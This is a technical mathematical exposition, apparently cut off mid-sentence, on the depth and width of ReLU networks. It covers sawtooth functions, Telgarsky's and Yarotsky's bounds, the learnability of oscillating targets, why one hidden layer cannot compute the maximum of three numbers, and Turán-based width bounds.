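Take the $n = 2^k$ points $i/2^k$ for $i = 0, \dots, n-1$ and label each with the value of $T^k$ there, so that the labels alternate between 0 and 1. Let $g$ be a function with $p$ pieces, and let it predict the label 1 wherever $g(x) \ge 1/2$. Each piece crosses the height $1/2$ at most once, and $g$ may also touch it at a breakpoint, so the prediction is constant on each of at most $2p$ intervals. Intervals that hold one or two points account for at most $4p$ points in total. Each remaining interval holds at least three points, and since their labels alternate, $g$ gets at least a third of them wrong. The fraction of wrong labels is therefore at least

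$$\frac{n - 4p}{3n},$$

which is at least $1/6$ when $p \le n/8 = 2^{k-3}$.

Average error takes one more step, because $g$ could be on the wrong side of $1/2$ and still be close to $T^k$ if $T^k$ hardly moved away from $1/2$. It does move away. The height $1/2$ divides the graph of $T^k$ into $2^k + 1$ stretches that lie alternately below and above it. Between the graph and the line at height $1/2$, each stretch encloses a triangle of area $2^{-k}/4$, or half of that at the two ends of the interval. If $g$ stays on the wrong side throughout a stretch, the distance $|T^k - g|$ is at least $|T^k - 1/2|$ there, so $g$ loses at least that area. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that when $g$ has at most a quarter as many stretches as $T^k$, it is on the wrong side throughout at least a quarter of the stretches of $T^k$. The average of $|T^k - g|$ over $[0,1]$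 is then at least

$$\frac{2^k + 1}{4} \cdot \frac{2^{-k}}{8} > \frac{1}{32} .$$

For comparison, the constant function $1/2$ has average error $1/4$.

Since $g$ has at most $2p$ stretches, the condition $p \le 2^{k-3}$ suffices here too. A network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ satisfies it whenever $(w+1)^L \le 2^{k-3}$. For $k = 43$, a network with 43 hidden layers of width 2 (86 neurons) computes the target function exactly, but every network in the table below gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong and has average error above $1/32$.

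| Hidden layers | Ruled out up to width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,099,511,627,775 |
| 2 | 1,048,575 |
| 4 | 1,023 |
| 8 | 31 |
| 20 | 3 |

Telgarsky's paper of 2016 gives the result in a more general form. For all integers $k \ge 1$ and $d \ge 1$ there is a function $f$ of $d$ inputs, computed by a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ neurons, such that every ReLU network $g$ with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ neurons satisfies

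$$\int_{[0,1]^d} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx \ge \frac{1}{64} .$$

These layer counts include the output neuron, so $k$ layers means $k - 1$ hidden layers. The function is $f(x) = T^{k^3+4}(x_1)$, and each tent takes two layers because Telgarsky applies ReLU to its output as well. For more than one input, the proof fixes all coordinates except $x_1$, applies the bound along the resulting line, and averages over all such lines. With $k = 10$, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 neurons, and the theorem excludes networks with at most 10 layers and 1,024 neurons.

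These numbers can be improved considerably for ReLU networks. Telgarsky chose $k^3$ so that the theorem would also cover other neurons, such as those that compute a maximum or a polynomial, and composing polynomials can add crossings much faster. The same theorem shows that sums of decision trees with up to $2^{k^3}$ nodes in total cannot approximate the hard function. For ReLU alone, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a version where about $k^2$ layers suffice for the deep network and the average error is at least $1/32$. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) keeps the depths $k^3$ and $k$ but raises the size needed by the shallower network from order $2^k$ to order $2^{k^2}$. It also replaces Telgarsky's single hard function for each $k$ with a continuum of them.

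Sawtooths are unusually easy for deep networks to fit, even among functions on a finite set of points. The deep network fits alternating labels on about $2^{k^3}$ points, but Telgarsky also proved that a network of this size gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong on most random labelings of far fewer points, of order $k^9$ up to logarithmic factors.

Counting linear pieces separates networks whose depth grows from networks of fixed depth, but between two fixed depths it can give only polynomial lower bounds on width. If a network with $L'$ hidden layers of width $w'$ computes $f$, then $f$ has at most $(w'+1)^{L'}$ pieces on any line. The largest width this count can prove necessary for a network with $L$ hidden layers to compute $f$ is therefore about $(w'+1)^{L'/L}$. For example, if three hidden layers of width $w'$ suffice, the count can't prove that two hidden layers need width more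 than about $w'^{3/2}$.

### Smooth functions

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so it cannot equal $x^2$ on any interval. The number of linear pieces limits how accurately it can approximate $x^2$.

Suppose a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ approximates $x^2$ on $[0,1]$. It has at most $(w+1)^L$ pieces, so one of them has length at least $h = (w+1)^{-L}$. On an interval of length $h$, the best affine approximation to $x^2$ has maximum error $h^2/8$. To reach maximum error $\varepsilon$ the network therefore needs

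$$w \ge (8\varepsilon)^{-1/(2L)} - 1 .$$

A deep network reaches the same accuracy with few neurons, as Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed with the help of the sawtooth. Let $f_m$ be the function that equals $x^2$ at the points $i/2^m$ and is affine between them. Halving the intervals from $f_{m-1}$ to $f_m$ leaves the old grid points alone and lowers the value at each new midpoint. The drop at a midpoint is a quarter of the squared interval length, which is $(2^{-(m-1)})^2/4 = 4^{-m}$ everywhere on the grid. The difference $f_{m-1} - f_m$ is thus a sawtooth of height $4^{-m}$, namely $T^m(x)/4^m$. Since $f_0(x) = x$, adding up the corrections gives

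$$f_m(x) = x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{T^s(x)}{4^s}, \qquad \max_{0 \le x \le 1} |x^2 - f_m(x)| = 4^{-(m+1)} .$$

The network already computes $T, T^2, \dots, T^m$ one after another, so it only has to carry the running sum from layer to layer. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) does this with width at most 5. Each additional hidden layer divides the error by four.

The table compares this network with the widths that the lower bound requires at fixed depth.

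| Maximum error | Width with 1 hidden layer | Width with 2 | Width with 3 | Layers of width 5 that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | at least 353 | at least 18 | at least 7 | 9 |
| $10^{-12}$ | at least 353,553 | at least 594 | at least 70 | 19 |

How much depth helps depends on the accuracy required. At an error of $10^{-2}$, the width bound for one hidden layer is 3, and depth does not help. At $10^{-12}$, the deep network has 95 neurons and the one-layer network has hundreds of thousands. With a sawtooth, in contrast, the error stays fixed and the function gets harder to approximate.

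Yarotsky proved the lower bound for every non-affine function with continuous second derivatives. A network with $L$ hidden layers and maximum error $\varepsilon$ needs at least $c\,\varepsilon^{-1/(2L)}$ neurons, where $c > 0$ depends on the function and on $L$. Any such function is strictly convex or strictly concave along some segment of the input space, and the proof applies the argument for $x^2$ on that segment.

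The upper bound extends to polynomials because networks that square accurately can be combined to multiply accurately, using $xy = \tfrac12\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big)$. Yarotsky combined local Taylor polynomials to approximate any function of $d$ inputs with $n$ bounded derivatives, using on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers and $\varepsilon^{-d/n}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ neurons. This is fewer neurons than the lower bound for $L$ hidden layers when $d/n < 1/(2L)$, which for two inputs and three hidden layers means more than twelve bounded derivatives. However, for all $d$ and $n$, Yarotsky also found a function with $n$ bounded derivatives for which networks of any depth cannot keep the number of neurons below order $\varepsilon^{-d/(9n)}$ for all small $\varepsilon$.

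Two other groups obtained similar results at about the same time. Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, used networks that mix ReLU neurons with neurons that output only 0 or 1. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, measured the average squared error instead of the maximum error. This makes the lower bound stronger, since a network can have a small average error and still be far off at a few inputs. On an interval of length $h$, the squared error of the best affine approximation to $x^2$ integrates to $h^5/180$. If $p$ intervals have total length 1, the sum of these errors is smallest when the intervals are equal in length, and it is then $p^{-4}/180$. The root of the average squared error is thus at least about $(w+1)^{-2L}/13.4$, which shrinks at the same rate as the bound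 on the maximum error. Safran and Shamir proved that for a wide family of twice-differentiable functions, depth and width polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ suffice for error $\varepsilon$, while a network of constant depth needs width polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

### Periodic points

Repeatedly applying functions other than the tent can also produce many pieces. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, credit Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019 and 2020) with extending Telgarsky's result to further families of functions. Their criterion comes from dynamical systems and concerns periodic points, which return to themselves after a number of steps. Suppose a continuous function $f$ cycles through three points $a < b < c$, with $f(a) = b$, $f(b) = c$ and $f(c) = a$. Then $f$ maps $[a,b]$ across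 $[b,c]$, and it maps $[b,c]$ across both intervals. Each further application of $f$ turns one crossing of $[a,b]$ into one of $[b,c]$, and one crossing of $[b,c]$ into one of each. The number of crossings grows like the Fibonacci numbers, so $f^k$ goes up and down at least on the order of $1.618^k$ times and has exponentially many pieces. The tent has such a cycle, $2/7 \to 4/7 \to 6/7 \to 2/7$.

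### Steep slopes

The function $T^k$ has slope $\pm 2^k$ almost everywhere, as Telgarsky noted in his first paper. A function of one input can force shallow networks to have exponential width at constant error only if it has exponentially steep slopes. Suppose $f$ on $[0,1]$ is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $K|x - y|$ between any two points $x$ and $y$. Interpolating $f$ linearly at $N + 1$ evenly spaced points gives an error of at most $K/(2N)$, and a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons can compute the interpolation. So if every such network has an error above $\varepsilon$ somewhere, then $K > 2\varepsilon N$.

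Exact computation does not have this restriction. The interpolation $f_m$ of $x^2$ has $2^m$ pieces, although its slope never exceeds 2. Amrami and Goldberg (2021), in *A Simple Geometric Proof for the Benefit of Depth in ReLU Networks*, give a two-input example where the network must decide whether a point lies inside a regular polygon with $2^{m+1}$ sides. Moving every second corner slightly outwards gives $2^m$ points outside the polygon, and the segment between any two of them passes through it. If two of these points lay in the same convex region on which the network is affine, its output would be negative at both and therefore along the whole segment, including the part inside the polygon, where it should not be. The network thus needs at least $2^m$ such regions, and since a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ has at most $w^{2L}$ regions on two inputs, this network's width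 is at least $2^{m/(2L)}$.

A deep network folds the plane instead. It takes the absolute values of both coordinates, rotates the plane, folds it again along an axis, and repeats this until only one side of the polygon remains. A single line then separates the inside from the outside. The network uses about $m$ layers of width at most 4. Folds and rotations preserve lengths along any path, so the slope of the final score does not grow with $m$. However, neighbouring sides of the polygon are almost parallel, and a polygon with far fewer sides classifies nearly all points correctly.

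*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) measures a network by the size of its weights rather than its number of neurons. It bounds the weights of the first layer, requires the absolute weights into each later hidden neuron to sum to at most 1, and uses the sum of the absolute output weights as the measure. The later hidden layers then cannot make the slope steeper, because ReLU does not increase slopes and a weighted sum with absolute weights totaling at most 1 is no steeper than its steepest term. The slope $2^k$ of $T^k$ must come from the output weights, so their sum grows exponentially with $k$ at any depth. For functions of one input, the paper proves that adding layers enlarges the set of functions available for a given sum by at most a constant factor that does not depend on depth. For several inputs, it shows that networks with a bounded sum cannot oscillate rapidly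 in any direction. Depth therefore helps with the sawtooth by multiplying slopes from layer to layer, and this benefit disappears when networks are measured by their weights.

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves an exponential gap between every two consecutive fixed depths without counting regions, but it also involves exponential scales. For each fixed $L \ge 1$, there are 1-Lipschitz functions of $d$ inputs that a network with $L + 1$ hidden layers and width of order $d^4$ can compute, while every network with $L$ hidden layers and width at most $2^d/(2dL)$ has an average squared error of at least $1/24$. The proof reduces approximating a function at one depth to approximating the previous function with one layer fewer. However, the input distribution lies at exponential distance from the origin, and scaling the inputs down to ordinary size makes the function exponentially steep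 instead.

### Whether training finds the sawtooth

Malach and colleagues give a reason to expect that gradient descent will not learn functions like $T^n$, even in a network deep enough to compute them. They consider a square wave $f_n$ on $[0,1]^d$ that depends only on $x_1$ and alternates between $1$ and $-1$ on successive intervals of length $2^{-n}$. Inputs are uniformly distributed, and the loss for an output $z$ is $\max(0, 1 - f_n(x)\,z)$, so a network that always outputs 0 has loss 1.

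Let $g_\theta$ be the network with parameters $\theta$. As long as its outputs stay below 1 in size, the derivative of the average loss with respect to a parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ f_n(x)\, \frac{\partial g_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right].$$

This measures how well $\partial g_\theta / \partial \theta_i$, as a function of the input, lines up with the square wave. Suppose this function is $K$-Lipschitz. On two neighbouring intervals, where $f_n$ has opposite signs, its contributions cancel up to at most $K \cdot 2^{-2n}$. There are $2^{n-1}$ such pairs, so the derivative is at most $K\,2^{-n-1}$. For $n = 50$ and $K = 100$ this is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. Gradient descent therefore barely moves the parameters, and at the next step they are still in the neighbourhood where the Lipschitz bound holds.

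The theorem of Malach and colleagues replaces the square wave with any bounded sequence of functions $f_n$ that shallow networks approximate badly. Let $\alpha(n)$ grow faster than every polynomial, and suppose that no network with two hidden layers and width up to $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ gets the loss below $1 - 1/\alpha(n)$. If $g_\theta$ has $p(n)$ parameters, then $T$ further steps of gradient descent after the first lower the loss by at most a constant times

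$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,p(n)}\;T^2}{\alpha(n)},$$

where the constant also depends on the step size, on the bound for $|f_n|$ and on how smooth the network is at its starting point. For polynomially many parameters and steps this is negligible. The proof uses the fact that two hidden layers can approximate any Lipschitz function of the input. If some derivative $\partial g_\theta/\partial\theta_i$ lined up noticeably with $f_n$, a shallow network that approximates this derivative would line up with $f_n$ too, and the assumption rules that out.

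For the square wave, the assumption about shallow networks follows from region counting. On any stretch of a line where the network's sign is constant, the intervals where $f_n = 1$ cancel those where $f_n = -1$, except for at most one interval of length $2^{-n}$. A network with few pieces can therefore do only slightly better than the constant output 0. Malach and colleagues work this out for networks with up to $\sqrt n$ layers and polynomial width.

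The theorem assumes that training uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution, or that gradient with random noise added. Abbe and Sandon had shown that stochastic gradient descent on single examples can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, so a comparable theorem for that method would need unproved assumptions about computational hardness. The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, because the derivative of a ReLU network with respect to a weight jumps as the input varies and so is not Lipschitz. Malach and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too but leave the proof to later work. The number of inputs $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and learning fails because of the target's steepness. Rescaling the tiny gradients to normal size does not help in practice, because computers store numbers with finite precision.

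This objection does not apply to the smooth functions. A single hidden layer of modest width already approximates $x^2$ well, so gradient descent has a signal to follow, and depth matters only for reaching high accuracy. Training may still not find the sawtooth corrections that provide this accuracy. Safran cites the result of Malach and colleagues among the evidence that such oscillating representations are hard to learn, and random initialization starts far from them because it yields only a few breakpoints per neuron on average.

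### Why the method fails for the maximum

The maximum function has none of these problems, since it is 1-Lipschitz for every $d$ and has only $d$ regions. But because it has so few regions, counting them gives almost no information about the depth or width needed to compute it.

Along a line $x = a + tv$, each coordinate is an affine function $a_i + t v_i$, so $\mathrm{Max}_d$ becomes the maximum of $d$ affine functions of $t$. The slope of such a maximum only increases with $t$, and each coordinate is the largest on at most one interval. There are therefore at most $d$ pieces, and the count gives

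$$w \ge d^{1/L} - 1 .$$

For $d = 256$ and two hidden layers, this gives a minimum width of 15, and the cruder bound $(2w)^L$ gives 8. Safran used graph theory to show that a network with two hidden layers needs width above 8,000 to compute $\mathrm{Max}_{256}$.

Larger slices of the input space give a weaker bound. On a plane, $\mathrm{Max}_{256}$ still has at most 256 regions, but two layers of five neurons can have up to $16 \times 16 = 256$, so the width bound drops to 5. On the whole space it drops to 4, because four neurons can have 16 on/off patterns. For one hidden layer, counting regions along a line gives a lower bound of 255 on the width, even though no network with one hidden layer computes the maximum of three or more numbers. Region counting cannot prove such impossibility results, because more width always allows more regions.

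The maximum has few linear regions, and using it as a building block for a function with many more still gives only a weak bound. On $[0,1]$, the sawtooth $T^k$ is the difference of two convex functions, one with a breakpoint at each valley and the other at each peak. Each is the maximum of at most $d = 2^{k-1} + 1$ affine functions, so two copies of a width-$w$ network for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ compute $T^k$ with width at most $2w$. For $k = 9$, this means $d = 257$ and 512 pieces, so $(2w+1)^2 \ge 512$ and $w \ge 11$. The bound is exponential in $k$, but so is $d$, which makes the bound only a small power of $d$. The same happens with polygons. A point is inside a polygon with $D$ sides exactly when the maximum of $D$ linear functions is below a threshold, and the bound of Amrami and Goldberg becomes roughly $D^{1/(2L)}$.

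Counting pieces along one line at a time also leaves out where the pieces meet. A line crosses at most 255 of the 32,640 ridges of $\mathrm{Max}_{256}$, and 15 neurons in each of two layers can produce 255 breakpoints along it. But the same neurons must also produce the ridges that other lines cross, and any breakpoints they create where $\mathrm{Max}_{256}$ has no ridge must cancel.

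## Why one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers

Unlike region counting, the positions of the ridges rule out networks with one hidden layer at every width. Such a network has creases only along whole hyperplanes, whereas each ridge of the maximum of three numbers ends where all three numbers are equal.

Mukherjee and Basu proved in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) that no ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$. The same holds for $\mathrm{Max}_3$, because fixing $x_3 = 0$ in a network for $\mathrm{Max}_3$ gives a network for $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$. Fixing an input changes only the first layer's weights and biases, so the depth and width stay the same.

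### Neurons that share a hyperplane

A network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons computes

$$N(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\,[w_i \cdot x + b_i]_+ ,$$

and neuron $i$ switches on the hyperplane $w_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$. Mukherjee and Basu took the set of points where $N$ is not differentiable to be precisely the union of these $h$ hyperplanes. Safran noticed that this is not always true, because neurons that switch on the same hyperplane can cancel one another's crease. The claim already fails for the three-neuron network $\max(a, b) = [a]_+ - [-a]_+ + [b-a]_+$. Two of its neurons switch where $a = 0$, but $\max(a,b)$ has no crease there.

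The impossibility proof needs only that the creases of a network with one hidden layer, the points where it is not differentiable, form whole hyperplanes. If neurons could cancel a crease along half of a hyperplane and leave the other half, one hidden layer could produce a ridge that ends. Safran's repaired lemma rules this out by showing that the creases of a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons form a union of at most $h$ whole hyperplanes.

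The proof first rewrites the network so that no two neurons share a hyperplane. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, does this in a compact way. Neurons with $w_i = 0$ or $a_i = 0$ add only a constant, so we can move them into $c$. Any other neuron's term equals $a_i \|w_i\|\,[u \cdot x - t]_+$, where $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of $w_i$ and $t = -b_i/\|w_i\|$. Two neurons on the same hyperplane have either the same $u$ and $t$ or opposite ones, $-u$ and $-t$. In the second case the identity $[-z]_+ = [z]_+ - z$ reverses one of the neurons at the cost of an affine term. All neurons on a hyperplane $H$ therefore merge into one, and

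$$N(x) = A(x) + \sum_{H} \kappa_H\,[u_H \cdot x - t_H]_+ , \qquad \kappa_H = \sum_{i \text{ on } H} a_i \|w_i\| ,$$

where $A$ is affine.

The neurons on $H$ cancel exactly when $\kappa_H = 0$. In the network for $\max(a,b)$, the two neurons on the line $a = 0$ have $\kappa = 1 - 1 = 0$. Three or more neurons can cancel too: $[x]_+ - [2x]_+ + [-x]_+$ has $\kappa = 1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ and equals $-x$. After we delete the hyperplanes with $\kappa_H = 0$, at most $h$ remain.

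Near a point on none of the remaining hyperplanes, no term switches, so $N$ is affine and has no crease there. Near a point of $H$ that lies on none of the other hyperplanes, only the term for $H$ switches. The slope of $N$ in the direction $u_H$ therefore changes by $\kappa_H \neq 0$ across $H$, so $N$ is not differentiable at that point.

This leaves the points where several hyperplanes cross. Safran argues that the slope changes there along any direction that lies in none of the hyperplanes. This step needs a small correction, because $[x_1]_+ - [x_2]_+$ has a crease along each axis but is zero along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$. A limit argument avoids choosing a direction, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses one for sums of piecewise linear functions. If a piecewise linear function is differentiable at a point, it is affine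 near that point, so the points where it is not differentiable form a closed set. The other hyperplanes meet $H$ in finitely many flat sets of dimension $n - 2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and these cannot cover any patch of $H$. Every crossing point on $H$ is therefore a limit of points where $N$ is not differentiable, so $N$ is not differentiable there either.

The argument also limits how sharp a crease can be. If $N$ is $L$-Lipschitz on a ball, the slopes on the two sides of $H$ lie between $-L$ and $L$, so $|\kappa_H| \le 2L$ for every $H$ that cuts the ball. Large weights can cancel only among neurons that share a hyperplane. Shmalo uses this to prove that a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, to fit $n$ noisy labels, whatever the size of its weights. Bubeck and Sellke had already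 constructed networks with two hidden layers and unbounded weights that violate such a bound.

The lemma depends on $H$ having points that lie on no other hyperplane. This fails if the inputs are restricted to the unit circle, because a line meets the circle in at most two points. Shmalo chooses four angles $A < B < C < D$ and four neurons that are on along the arcs from $A$ to $D$, $B$ to $D$, $B$ to $C$ and $A$ to $C$. Their output weights alternate in sign. Two neurons switch at each angle and their slope changes cancel, so the sum is smooth on the circle although the four lines are distinct.

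### Three rays

The function $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$ equals $0$ where both inputs are negative, and elsewhere it equals the larger input. Its ridges are three rays that start at the origin. The table shows each ray and how the function behaves on the other half of the same line.

| Ridge | Numbers that tie | Other half of the line | The function there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = x_2 > 0$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1 = x_2 < 0$ | $0$ |
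| $x_1 = 0,\; x_2 < 0$ | $0$ and $x_1$ | $x_1 = 0,\; x_2 > 0$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_2 = 0,\; x_1 < 0$ | $0$ and $x_2$ | $x_2 = 0,\; x_1 > 0$ | $x_1$ |

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons computes this function. By the lemma, the three rays together with the origin are a union of at most $h$ lines. Choose $h + 1$ distinct points on the first ray. Two of them lie on the same line of the union, which must be $x_1 = x_2$. This line contains $(-1,-1)$, so the network is not differentiable there. But the function is zero near that point, which is a contradiction. Since $h$ was arbitrary, no network with one hidden layer computes this function.

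The same proof works if the network only has to be correct for inputs between 0 and 1. We fix $x_3 = 1/2$, which leaves the function $\max\{1/2, x_1, x_2\}$ on the unit square. Its three ridges meet at $(1/2, 1/2)$, and the diagonal one would have to continue through $(1/4, 1/4)$, but the function is constant near that point. No network with one hidden layer computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ on $[0,1]^d$ for any $d \ge 3$, because setting all but three inputs to $0$ would turn it into a network for $\mathrm{Max}_3$ on $[0,1]^3$. Safran's width bounds for two hidden layers start from this fact.

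A short algebraic proof also works without ridges. Close to the origin, a neuron with a nonzero bias does not switch between active and inactive, so $N$ equals an affine function plus a sum of terms $a_i [w_i \cdot x]_+$. Since $[z]_+ - [-z]_+ = z$, the difference $N(x) - N(-x)$ is linear in $x$ for small $x$. For $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$ and a small $\varepsilon > 0$, this difference is $\varepsilon$ at both $(\varepsilon, 0)$ and $(0, \varepsilon)$. If it were linear, it would be $2\varepsilon$ at $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, but it is $\varepsilon$ there.

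The rewritten form of $N$ also shows exactly which piecewise linear functions one hidden layer can compute. Their creases must form whole hyperplanes, and the change of slope $\kappa_H$ must be the same along all of each hyperplane $H$. These conditions are also sufficient, because subtracting one neuron for each hyperplane removes every crease and leaves an affine function, which two more neurons can compute. At least one neuron per hyperplane is necessary, as *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) also shows. The function $\max(a,b)$ has a single hyperplane of creases and needs three neurons, one for that hyperplane and two for the affine part.

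The condition on the slope is needed too. The function

$$\max\{0, x_1, x_2\} + [x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ + [x_1 - x_2]_+$$

has creases along the whole of the lines $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_2$, so the shape of its crease set alone gives no contradiction. But on each line the slope changes twice as much on one half as on the other. One hidden layer cannot compute this function, since subtracting the last three terms would give a network for $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$.

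### A second layer can end a ridge

Two hidden layers do compute the function, because

$$\max\{0, x_1, x_2\} = [x_2]_+ + \big[\,x_1 - [x_2]_+\big]_+ .$$

The maximum of $0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals $[x_2]_+ + [x_1 - [x_2]_+]_+$, where $[t]_+ = \max\{0, t\}$. The first term is the larger of $0$ and $x_2$, and the second adds the amount, if any, by which $x_1$ exceeds it. A network with two hidden layers can compute this sum. The first layer has three neurons, $[x_2]_+$, $[x_1]_+$ and $[-x_1]_+$, and the second layer recovers $x_1$ as $[x_1]_+ - [-x_1]_+$. The second layer has two neurons, one for each term of the sum. On the input $(3, 1)$ the terms are $1$ and $2$, and on $(-1, 1)$ they are $1$ and $0$.

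The outer neuron switches where $x_1 = [x_2]_+$, which is a bent line like the one for $v_1$ in the example from Stargalla and colleagues. The line follows the lower half of the vertical axis up to the origin and then the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, so this one neuron produces two of the three ridges.

The third ridge comes from $[x_2]_+$, which has a crease along the whole horizontal axis. To the left of the origin the outer neuron is off, so the output keeps the crease. To the right it is on, and the output is $[x_2]_+ + x_1 - [x_2]_+ = x_1$. The two copies of $[x_2]_+$ cancel, so the ridge ends at the origin. One hidden layer cannot do this, because a neuron's crease has the same strength along its entire hyperplane. A second layer can, because the outer neuron passes on the crease of $[x_2]_+$ only where it is on.

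The tournament computes $\mathrm{Max}_3$ with two hidden layers, so two is the minimum for the maximum of three numbers. Networks therefore need at least two hidden layers to compute all piecewise linear functions of two or more variables.

### Why the argument stops at two hidden layers

To extend this argument to two hidden layers, we would need a shape that the ridges of every such network have, and a piecewise linear function whose ridges do not have it. But second-layer neurons can switch along many different shapes. For networks on the plane, *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists what a second-layer neuron can do inside one region of the first layer's arrangement. The neuron can stay unswitched throughout the region, switch along a segment that crosses it, switch along a ray that leaves it, or, for exceptional weights, have an argument that is zero on the entire region.

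*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, under a mild assumption on the network, a neuron's switching surface bends wherever it meets that of a neuron in an earlier layer. It can even close up. The function

$$\big[\,1 - |x_1| - |x_2|\,\big]_+$$

is the output of a network with four neurons in the first layer, two for each absolute value, and one in the second. Its graph is a pyramid above the diamond with corners $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$. The second-layer neuron switches along the edge of the diamond. The first-layer neurons switch along the two axes, but outside the diamond the second layer is off and hides their creases, so each axis contributes only a segment with two ends. With one hidden layer, every crease runs to infinity.

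Cancelling a crease takes special weights, while hiding it behind a second layer that is off does not. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that, for almost all weights, part of a first-layer hyperplane is missing from the creases of the output only where the entire second layer is off. The network for $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$ is an exception, since the crease along $x_2 = 0$ is missing where $x_1 > 0$, although the outer neuron is on there. If we change the inner weight from $1$ to $0.9$ and compute $[x_2]_+ + [x_1 - 0.9\,[x_2]_+]_+$, the crease reappears there as a change of $0.1$ in the slope in the direction of $x_2$. A lower bound for exact computation must also cover these exceptional weights, which include those of the networks that compute the maximum.

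Hertrich and colleagues studied what the ridge argument can prove when cancellation is restricted. They assumed that every neuron's output is linear as long as the order of the numbers $0, x_1, \dots, x_4$ does not change, so creases can appear only where two of these numbers are equal. Under this assumption, they proved with the help of a computer that no network with two hidden layers computes $\max\{0, x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4\}$. The assumption seemed natural, because a crease anywhere else would have to cancel before the output. But the result does not hold without it, since later constructions use such cancellations to compute the function with two hidden layers.

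For every piecewise linear function in the plane, if we multiply the unit direction of each ridge leaving any point by the ridge's change of slope, the results sum to zero. At the origin, the three ridges of $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$ contribute $(1,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$. A ridge can therefore end only where other ridges balance it. In a network with one hidden layer, the condition is stricter, because each ridge must continue in the opposite direction with the same change of slope.

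Gegenfurtner and colleagues recall from tropical geometry that the converse is also true. In any dimension, every pattern of ridges and slope changes that satisfies the corresponding rule belongs to a piecewise linear function, which is unique up to adding an affine function. Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function, so two hidden layers can produce every such pattern. The shape of a function's ridges alone therefore cannot rule out two hidden layers, and a lower bound at this depth has to account for the number of neurons.

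## Turán's theorem and the width of networks with two hidden layers

A second hidden layer can end a ridge only if the first layer contributes. In a network with two hidden layers that computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$, the first layer must contribute in this way for each set of three of the $d$ inputs, and Turán's theorem from graph theory gives a lower bound on the number of neurons this requires.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, introduced the argument for networks that approximate the maximum and whose weights are at most exponentially large in $d$. Their paper appeared at the SODA conference in 2024. Safran then adapted the argument to exact computation, where it needs no condition on the weights. For two hidden layers, the result is that every network that computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ on $[0,1]^d$ has width greater than

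$$\frac{d^2}{8} - \frac{d}{4} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

For $d = 256$ the lower bound is 8,127.5, so a width of 8,127 is not enough. The proof is by contradiction. A network narrower than the bound could be turned into a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible at any width.

### Mantel's and Turán's theorems

A graph consists of vertices and edges, where each edge joins two vertices. The complete graph on $d$ vertices has all $d(d-1)/2$ possible edges. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and a clique of three vertices is a triangle.

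Willem Mantel's theorem of 1907 states that a graph with $d$ vertices and more than $d^2/4$ edges contains a triangle. To prove it, suppose a graph has no triangles, and let $v$ be a vertex with the most neighbours, $\Delta$. No edge joins two neighbours of $v$, because they would form a triangle with $v$. Every edge therefore has an end among the $d - \Delta$ vertices that are not neighbours of $v$. Each of these vertices has at most $\Delta$ edges, so the graph has at most $\Delta(d - \Delta)$ edges, which is at most $d^2/4$ because the two factors add up to $d$.

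For even $d$ the threshold cannot be lower. If the vertices are split into two halves, and two vertices are joined exactly when they lie in different halves, the graph has $d^2/4$ edges. It has no triangle, because any three vertices include two from the same half.

Pál Turán extended the theorem to larger cliques in 1941. A graph with $d$ vertices and more than

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r-1}\right)\frac{d^2}{2}$$

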